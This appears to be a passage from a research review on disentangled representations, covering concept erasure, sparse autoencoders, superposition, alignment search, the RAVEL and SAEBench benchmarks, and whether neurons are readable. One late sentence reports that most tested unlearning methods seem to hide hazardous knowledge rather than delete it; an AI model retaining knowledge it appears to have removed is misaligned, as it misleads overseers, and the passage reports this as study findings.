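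Erasing gender from biographies did less damage to the codes of LLaMA and DeepSeek than to those of the older BERT and GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models have better disentangled codes, and that this makes information easier to erase from them. The evidence is indirect, because they largely infer the better disentanglement from the lower damage. The codes also differ in size: 768 numbers for BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 for LLaMA and 4,096 for DeepSeek.

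The method that comes closest to uniting separation and removal is a two-part autoencoder. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, encode x as z and give the decoder both z and the known attribute c. Training minimises

‖x − Dec(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

The decoder gets c for free, so z has no need to contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z reaches the limit H(X|C). The derivation is short. Since x determines c,

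I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z|C) = 0 + H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C) = H(X|C)

If C and Z are independent, I(C; Z) is zero, and if reconstruction is perfect, H(X|Z,C) is zero. The user can erase the attribute by keeping z and discarding c, and can restore or change it by supplying a value of c and running the decoder.

When gender accuracy on BERT codes of biographies was about 56%, or roughly chance, a classifier could still predict profession with 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The advantage over Obliviator held for the other three language models, but the LLaMA comparison was made at a gender accuracy of about 63%, so gender was not fully erased there.

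The theorem assumes that the model is perfectly trained and that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. The biographies violate the second assumption because the share of women varies between professions. In a simulation, slight dependence made both erasure and conversion only slightly worse.

Changing the attribute correctly also requires assuming that every rearrangement of the remaining information would change its distribution. A standard Gaussian doesn't meet this condition. Neither do the evenly spread angles of the two cars, so changing c could still mirror the angle.

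## Separating information in text and in language models

An image discriminator can pass gradients back through the pixels to the network that generated them. Words are discrete, so gradients cannot pass through a finished sentence in the same way. Researchers who split text codes into two parts have therefore mostly applied their penalties to the code itself.

### Style and content in a sentence

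John, Mou and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, trained an autoencoder on reviews labelled as positive or negative. The code has a style part s for the sentiment and a content part c for the rest. Besides the reconstruction loss, four small networks shape the code:

| Network reads | Network predicts | Encoder's aim |
|---|---|---|
| s | Sentiment | Make this easy |
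| c | Sentiment | Make this hard |
| c | Words in the review | Make this easy |
| s | Words in the review | Make this hard |

The last row addresses a gap in the image model of Mathieu and colleagues, which did not penalise the encoder for leaving pose information in s. It requires a definition of content, which John and colleagues took to be the words in the review, excluding sentiment words and very common words. This definition ignores word order, so "the waiter ignored the chef" and "the chef ignored the waiter" have the same content.

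To rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, the decoder combines the review's content part, c, with the average style part, s, of reviews that have that sentiment. On Yelp restaurant reviews, classifiers predicted sentiment with about 97% accuracy from s and 66% to 70% from c, compared with 60% from always guessing the more common label. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was about 82% from s and 67% to 69% from c, compared with 51% from guessing. The Amazon classifiers using c therefore improved on guessing by more than half as much as those using s.

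Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020) replaced the adversaries with a direct penalty on mutual information in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Their loss lowers I(s; c) while keeping s informative about the style label and c informative about the sentence. Since I(s; c) is hard to compute, they minimise an upper bound:

I(s; c) ≤ E[log p(s|c)] − E[log p(s|c′)]

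Here c comes from the same sentence as s, and c′ from an unrelated one. If s and c are independent, both terms are equal and the bound is zero. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8, the bound is 1.78 nats (0.64/0.36), while the true mutual information is 0.51 nats.

The bound is loose, but it never underestimates the information that s and c share as long as p(s|c) is the true conditional distribution. In practice, a network has to learn that distribution, and if it predicts the same distribution of s for every c, the estimate is zero however much s and c share. Cheng and colleagues reported better style transfer and content preservation than earlier methods, but their penalty can miss leakage for much the same reason that an adversary can.

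### Rewriting without separation

Lample, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) questioned whether rewriting needs a separated code. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting*, they first examined a model trained with an adversary to remove sentiment from its codes. As they raised the adversary's weight, the adversary got worse at predicting sentiment, but a new classifier trained on the final codes still recovered it easily. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same with the race, gender and age of tweet authors.

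Their own model has no adversary. It learns from a sentence x with known attributes y in two ways:

1. The encoder reads a corrupted copy of x, with some words missing or out of order, and the decoder rebuilds x from the code and y.
2. The model rewrites x with different attributes, which gives a new sentence x̃. It then has to recover x from x̃ and the original y.

In the second exercise, x̃ might be a negative version of a positive review. Its code may well reveal that it is negative, but the decoder has to produce a positive review, so it learns to follow y when the two conflict. This model rewrote text better than models trained to separate the attributes, and it could control several attributes at once, including sentiment, gender and product type.

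So a user can rewrite a review even if the code contains sentiment, but this model wouldn't help someone who wants to share the code without revealing the sentiment.

### More features than dimensions

Most language models are not trained to separate different kinds of information. A model such as Llama or Qwen reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector, partly through the neurons of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each of these neurons adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

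A language model represents each token with a few thousand numbers, which seem too few to encode all its information about cities, grammar, chemistry and other subjects. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction that is not quite at right angles to the others. This works only if few features are active at the same time.

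For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Suppose only the first is active, with a value of 1. To read a feature, the network measures how far the vector extends along that feature's direction, which gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. Setting negative values to zero then gives the correct value for all three. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, they interfere with each other, and each reads as 0.5. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks used such arrangements when the features were rarely active, and left out the less important features when they were active more often.

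If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must respond to several features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises that superposition and polysemanticity are distinct. For example, a layer with two neurons has room for two features, x and y, but if its neurons compute x + y and x − y, both are polysemantic without any superposition. Rotating the axes would fix that layer, but no rotation can give three features an axis each in two dimensions.

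### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving the features more room. It rewrites an activation vector h, which might have 4,000 numbers, as a longer vector f with perhaps 100,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero:

f = ReLU(W h + b) and ĥ = D f + d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of D, each of length 1, are the learned dictionary of feature directions. Training minimises

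‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

The second term can pick out the correct directions in the example with three features. A dictionary of those three directions describes each single-feature vector with one entry of size 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary with the four directions right, left, up and down also reconstructs every vector perfectly. But if one of the features points right, the other two each need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, so the average penalty is 1.24λ. Penalizing dependence between coordinates would not compare the dictionaries in this way.

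Penalising the sum of the entries also makes every feature come out slightly too weak. For a feature with a true value of 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Newer versions keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn thousands of features, of which a few dozen might apply to any one token, whereas a β-VAE or FactorVAE is meant to learn a few coordinates that vary independently and all apply to every image. The sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't require its features to be independent, so "fork" and "knife" can each have a feature even though they tend to occur together.

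Dependence still causes problems when one feature always implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S". If the two directions are at right angles, describing "snake" with both features adds 2λ to the loss, while using a single entry that points halfway between them adds only √2λ, or 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with a "snake" feature that includes the first letter and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "snake". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in trained sparse autoencoders and called it absorption. Deleting the "starts with S" feature would leave the first-letter information in place for every word whose own feature has absorbed it.

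### The same features in every run

If sparse autoencoders find features that really exist in a model, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the λ penalty were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

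Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They matched the features of two runs one to one and averaged the similarity of their directions, much as MCC does for factors. With suitable design choices, this average reached 0.80 on the activations of a language model. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, sizes and measures, and an average of 0.80 is possible even when many features have no good match.

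If each activation uses at most k features from a known dictionary, and every set of 2k directions in that dictionary is linearly independent, then each activation has only one such description. Two different descriptions would differ by a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Learning the dictionary requires further conditions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, prove that a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if the features are extremely sparse, the autoencoder's code is sparse, and the code has enough entries.

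These are assumptions about how the activations arise, like the ones that restored identifiability for images. The first assumption seems reasonable for "the Eiffel Tower", which few sentences mention, but doubtful for "this noun is plural". Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient, because two runs with the same bias toward absorbed features could agree and both be wrong.

### Swapping part of an activation

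A probe or a dictionary can find information that the model never uses. Rozanova and colleagues mention that some of it may be left over from earlier training. To find out what a model uses, one has to change its activations and see whether the output changes.

Erasing a feature is a crude way to test whether a model uses it. Rozanova and colleagues found that removing equally many random directions consistently made no difference to accuracy either, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a feature is unused. Erasure can even raise accuracy. One weak model improved from 57.2% to 66.2% after they erased information about how the two exchanged phrases were related in meaning, although the correct answer depends on that relationship. Another improved from 45.8% to 59.4% after they erased both relevant features together. Perhaps these models had been using the features wrongly, or the erasure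 disturbed something else.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced erasing with swapping in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for the part of an activation that holds a chosen variable. Suppose a model is processing "Paris is in the country of", and we want to find where it represents the country:

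1. Run the model on the sentence about Paris and on the same sentence about Tokyo, and record the activations h and h′ in one layer.
2. Replace the part of h that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part of h′:

   h_new = h + Rᵀ(R h′ − R h)

The k rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The run then continues from h_new. If the subspace holds the country, the model should answer "Japan". Gradient descent adjusts R to make that answer more likely, while leaving the model unchanged. The process is repeated with many pairs of cities.

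Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method requires the user to supply the variable and the correct answers. But it tests what the variable does in the model and can find it in any direction.

A swap can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use the swapped information. Let h = (a, 0), where a represents the country, and suppose the later layers depend only on the second number. That number is always 0 in normal use, so a has no effect on the output. But if we swap in the component along (1, 1)/√2 from an input with country a′, the second number becomes (a′ − a)/2, and the output changes with the country. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen in real models. The learned direction combined a direction that held the information but didn't affect the output with a normally inactive direction that could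 affect it.

### RAVEL and SAEBench

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned swapping into a test of separation in *RAVEL*. The dataset covers cities, people, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city has a country, a continent and a language, for example. A method has to find a part of the activation that changes one attribute and leaves the others as they were. It receives two scores:

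- **Cause** is how often the chosen attribute changes to that of the other entity.
- **Isolate** is how often the remaining attributes stay the same.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolate scores. Swapping nothing would give a cause score of 0 and an isolate score of 1, and swapping everything would give roughly the reverse. An overall score near 0.5 therefore shows no separation.

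In experiments on Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search that trains on both goals at once. The comparison isn't completely fair, because this version optimises the quantities that the RAVEL benchmark measures, though the benchmark does use entities and prompts that were not in the training data.

Sparse autoencoders have done less well. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change which country GPT-2 small places a city in without changing the continent, and the reverse. They tested four public sparse autoencoders and learned which features to swap for each. These struggled to match the plain coordinates of the activation, and none came close to distributed alignment search. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in a larger benchmark, *MIB*,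 and again found that distributed alignment search did best and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain coordinates.

Countries and continents are hard to separate because the country determines the continent. A model that places Paris in Japan but still in Europe represents a combination that never occurs. A code that sensibly derives the continent from the country would fail a test that requires changing the country alone. Country and language pose a milder version of this problem.

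SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), applies eight tests, including RAVEL, to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. The usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, did not reliably predict results on the other tests. For instance, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than others but did much better on the tests of separation, and their lead grew with dictionary size. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activation on its own. A small dictionary has no room for a separate "snake" feature, so it needs a "starts with S" feature that works for all such words, including "snake".

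### Are neurons already readable?

All these methods assume that single neurons are a poor place to look for separate kinds of information. The classic evidence was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked worse. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

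Nick Cammarata had started that project and helped describe the cat-and-car neuron. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued in this essay that the field had misread the evidence. The neuron seems to detect a V shape common to cats and cars. In another famous example, a circuit appeared to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

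Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller, related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The smaller jobs come from the way neurons develop during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

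The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata notes that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with whether two similar idioms in different languages count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. The same ambiguity applies to skin colour and hairstyle in the code of Hu and colleagues.

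Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Chris Potts, one of the researchers behind RAVEL, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

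In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its blocks of neurons. They grouped each neuron's activations by which other parts of the model drive the neuron and use its output, rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were still polysemantic.

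They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. With the description, that model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as loose as "American states" would probably be enough to pass it for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about strong activations, but weaker evidence about weak ones.

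Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little, because setting the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this test left out an always-on block of neurons. If that block is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a perfect description, an explanation of one token in the largest model could involve hundreds of thousands of them. This doesn't refute the 90%, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but it supports Nanda's view that readable neurons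 don't change the big picture very much.

The terms of Eastwood and Williams help to show where the disagreement lies. If most neurons have one job, they are close to modular, but they can still be far from complete, with each fact spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found roughly this combination in work for Anthropic's fellows programme. A neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

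Their 1% figure is also based on a narrower test than "one job". One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but does one thing if judged by its output. An auditor looking for discussion of hacking would care about the texts, while somebody tracing how the model recalls a name would care about the output.

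Neurons and sparse autoencoders may also suit different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, so models close to full capacity compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the MLP neurons. If so, most MLP neurons could be readable directly, while the residual stream would still need a sparse autoencoder. The RAVEL comparisons don't settle this, because their "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

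In practical tests by Shone and Dunlap, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead.

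## Whether separated codes help with later tasks

Bengio and colleagues recommended separating the factors as a precaution, and later researchers claimed more specific benefits. Wang and colleagues credit separated codes with better explainability, controllability, robustness and generalisation. According to many papers, a model trained on such codes should also need fewer labelled examples.

Tests of these claimed benefits are hard to interpret, because a well-separated code usually differs in other ways from the codes it is compared with. It may hold more information about the image, or its encoder may have been trained with more supervision. A controlled experiment would compare a separated code with a rotated copy of itself, which holds the same information in mixed form, but researchers have mostly compared different trained encoders.

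### Fewer labelled examples

In their study of 12,600 models, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes help classifiers learn from fewer labels. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, once with 100 labelled images and once with 10,000, and divided the accuracy with 100 images by the accuracy with 10,000. The ratio should be close to 1 if a classifier needs few labelled images to learn from a code. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

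The ratio can rank a less accurate code higher. A code with accuracies of 40% and 50% gets 0.8, while a code with 60% and 90% gets 0.67, although it is more accurate at both sizes. Locatello and colleagues also warned that their models had not separated the factors reliably, so codes that separate them better might give a different result.

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) did find a benefit. Their task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the pictures in each row match on one, two or three factors. For example, the objects might be all red in the first row and all blue in the second. If the third row starts with two green objects, the missing one must be green. The network chooses among six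 answers.

"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" trained 360 encoders without labels on dSprites and 3D Shapes, then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each encoder. Early in training, the networks did better on codes with higher FactorVAE scores, and these scores predicted accuracy much better than the encoder's reconstruction error did. By the end of training, disentanglement scores were only weakly related to accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better.

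The benefit was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so "few samples" here means up to 640,000 puzzles.

The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ, since both used the same six kinds of variational autoencoder. A classifier reading a factor from one code only has to find the information somewhere in it, but a network solving a puzzle has to detect that several pictures agree on colour while differing in other ways. In a separated code, one coordinate stays constant across those pictures. The FactorVAE score measures almost exactly this property, while MIG and SAP measure something else and were only weakly related to success on the puzzles.

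The benefit may also depend on the dataset. Locatello and colleagues found that accuracy on later tasks rose with most disentanglement scores on dSprites, and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but not on their other datasets. They suspected that some of the scores partly measure how much information a code holds.

Separation itself may well have helped with the puzzles, because most encoders reconstructed the images well and the remaining differences in reconstruction predicted little early on. But the evidence is a correlation across encoders. Locatello and colleagues later repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of images. Encoders with a lower reconstruction error on the pairs gave better results, again only when there were few puzzles. Mixing the factors raises the error in their method, so a low error can reflect better separation, more information or both.

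### New combinations of familiar factors

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether separated codes help a model handle new combinations of familiar factors, such as a large blue ball when it has seen only large red balls and small blue ones. They used three levels of difficulty. In the easiest test on dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and left one combination out of training. In a harder test, they left out all squares in the right half of the image, about a sixth of the data, though the models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the hardest test, they left out every shape on the right.

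The models succeeded on the test with a single missing combination but failed both harder tests, whatever their disentanglement score. When the correct output was a square on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with better separated codes tended to draw a different shape that had appeared there in training. A decoder given the true factor values also drew the wrong shape, so imperfect separation in the encoder cannot fully explain the failures.

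Montero and colleagues wondered whether plain reconstruction gave the networks too little reason to combine factors. They therefore trained a network to copy one chosen property from one image into another, which led it to separate the factors well. The table shows its loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct image:

| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Loss on training images | Loss on left-out images |
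|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| Every image with a certain pair of factor values | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| A whole range of one factor | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

Mahon and colleagues objected that reconstructions depend on the decoder as well as the code, and that pixel errors are a poor measure of image quality. They instead trained classifiers to recognise new combinations from the code, and the classifiers did better when the code was better separated.

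Encoders can fail too. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) found that encoders with nearly perfect separation on the training data still put unseen combinations of factors in the wrong place, close to combinations they had seen. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made the same mistake. The two findings are compatible, since separation could improve the average result without solving the hard cases.

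Montero and colleagues also found that the models could handle unseen pairs of floor colour and wall colour, which affect different pixels, but not unseen pairs of shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. A network can learn the floor and wall parts of the image separately, but to handle a square in a new position it must have learned how shape and position combine.

This distinction doesn't explain every result. The models that Träuble and colleagues trained on 3D Shapes handled unseen pairs of object size and viewing angle, although both affect the object's pixels. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports success even with unseen pairs of shape and colour, where competing models often drew the shape that had been paired with that colour in training. But its evidence for this is a selection of reconstructed images, and the method also uses linear classifiers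 to shape the code.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 approaches across more than 2,000 models. The approaches included a β-VAE, methods trained on pairs, fully supervised networks and networks pretrained on the ImageNet photographs. All of them generalized poorly, and did worse as the images became more realistic. When a factor had a value outside the training range, the models usually predicted one inside it. If only one factor was outside its range, they still predicted the others fairly well.

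More supervision and pretraining therefore didn't solve the problem. This doesn't contradict the theorems about recovering factors from pairs because, as Schott and colleagues point out, those guarantees hold only for the training distribution.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* looks for the cause inside the decoder. The network receives x and y as separate inputs and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. It is trained on positions everywhere except a square in the middle of the image. When the target is inside that square, the network draws several spots, blending training images that share the target's x or y. Its later layers had mixed the two inputs back together.

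A penalty that forces each coordinate's effect on the image into a few simple patterns helped, and so did adding training images of stripes, one vertical stripe for each x and one horizontal stripe for each y. With spots alone, the number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly with the cube of the image's width. Doubling the width therefore required about eight times as many images, compared with only twice as many when stripes were added. The inputs were perfectly separated in every case, so the improvement must have come from the penalty or the new training data.

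All these image experiments used small networks or simple scenes, so today's largest models may not fail in the same way. The study with the spots leaves open whether transformers and large diffusion models combine factors correctly.

Results for text look more favourable. In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng and Lapata (2021) modified a model that converts one sequence into another. Their model encodes the source sentence again for each output word, taking into account the words already produced, rather than encoding it only once. They report codes that were less mixed and better handling of new combinations in translation and in semantic parsing, which converts sentences into formal expressions.

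A follow-up, *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Zheng and Lapata, 2022), re-encoded only part of the code, and only at intervals, to save computation. This improved the results further, including on a new translation benchmark built from combinations that occur naturally in text. But repeated encoding also gives the model more computation and access to its own output. Either could explain the improvement, and better separation could be a side effect.

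### From simulation to real images

Researchers can render as many labelled images as they like, so it would be useful if codes learned from renderings worked on photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the MPI3D dataset to study this. In the dataset, a robot arm holds an object in front of three cameras. The images cover about a million combinations of seven factors, and each combination appears as a photograph, a realistic rendering and a simplified rendering.

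They trained 270 models with the same six unsupervised methods. Encoders trained on renderings had clearly lower MIG on the photographs than encoders trained on the photographs. The choice of method and settings transferred better. The method and settings that did best on realistic renderings beat a random choice on photographs 72% of the time, and those that did best on simplified renderings did so 78% of the time. Locatello and colleagues found corresponding figures below 60% for transfer between datasets, but their datasets showed different scenes with different factors.

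Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, examined whether separation is useful for real images. They used a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, plus 1,809 photographs of the real set-up. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They then trained regressors to predict the factors from the codes of images with only some cube colours, and tested them on images with other colours or on photographs. Better separation was a good predictor of accuracy on these unfamiliar images.

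A likely reason is that a regressor for the cube's position can ignore colour when colour has its own coordinate. The test did not include accuracy for colour itself, so it measured the kind of robustness that Schott and colleagues had also found, in which the other factors can still be predicted when one is unfamiliar.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from separation alone. Only models trained on pairs separated all the factors, so separation and supervision increased together. Among those models, the ones with better separation also tended to have lower reconstruction error. Network size is less likely to explain the differences, because all 1,080 models used the same large architecture. Size did matter for learning good codes, since none of the models that Dittadi and colleagues trained with the usual smaller architecture captured every factor.

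*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023) transfers a puck-pushing policy from simulation to a real robot. The method learns separate codes for the robot and the object from 500 real images, then fits a linear map between the simulated and real codes. The robot reached the goal in 23 of 30 trials (77%), but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 59% to 88%. The real-robot test did not include a code that mixes robot and object information for comparison, so the linear map might have worked without separation.

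### Controllable generation

Separated codes are meant to let a user change one thing in an image and leave the rest alone. This was a main theme of a workshop at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference, described in *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The organisers write that the field had relied largely on synthetic datasets and lacked good benchmarks for realistic data. The nine accepted papers cover photographs, video, driving scenes, 3D scans and brain signals, and several build on diffusion models. For most of the papers, the organisers report improvements over earlier methods without giving figures.

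One paper adds a separated code to an existing image editor. A text prompt describes what to change, and the code, which comes from a frozen encoder, specifies what to preserve. This reduced unwanted changes, but any detailed code of the original image might do the same. Testing whether the separation itself helps would require a comparison with a mixed code of the same size.

Another method, TA-Dis, uses a model trained on images with captions to check whether changes to the code match changes in meaning. It separated factors in realistic images better than earlier methods based on variational autoencoders or diffusion. Captions name the factors people care about, so they provide supervision that most of those methods lack.

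DiViD is a video model designed to separate a person's appearance from their movement. It takes appearance from the first frame and movement from the difference between each later frame and the first. Subtraction removes a still background completely, but when a face moves, the difference contains pixels from the face, so the movement code can include information about identity. DiViD also penalises overlap between the two codes by pushing them towards right angles, but this doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

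A large model can also make a learned separated code unnecessary. In another workshop paper, GPT-4o describes a photograph in words and then generates a similar one from the description, sometimes also using a tiny compressed copy of the original. The method was competitive at about 0.001 bits per pixel, or 250 bytes for a two-megapixel photograph. A user could edit the description directly, but the pretrained model has to supply almost all the detail.

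The workshop's biomedical example is FusionGen, which generates artificial brain recordings (EEG) to help train brain–computer interfaces when real recordings are scarce. It replaces parts of one recording's code with the most similar parts of another's. On four public datasets, it beat other ways of generating extra training data. This improvement could come from more varied training data, even if the parts of the code didn't correspond to separate factors.

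The comparison of DisCoVR with an earlier adversarial model on blood cells is more informative. The two models removed information about stimulation equally well, so DisCoVR's advantage on cell type probably came from keeping more information in the shared code.
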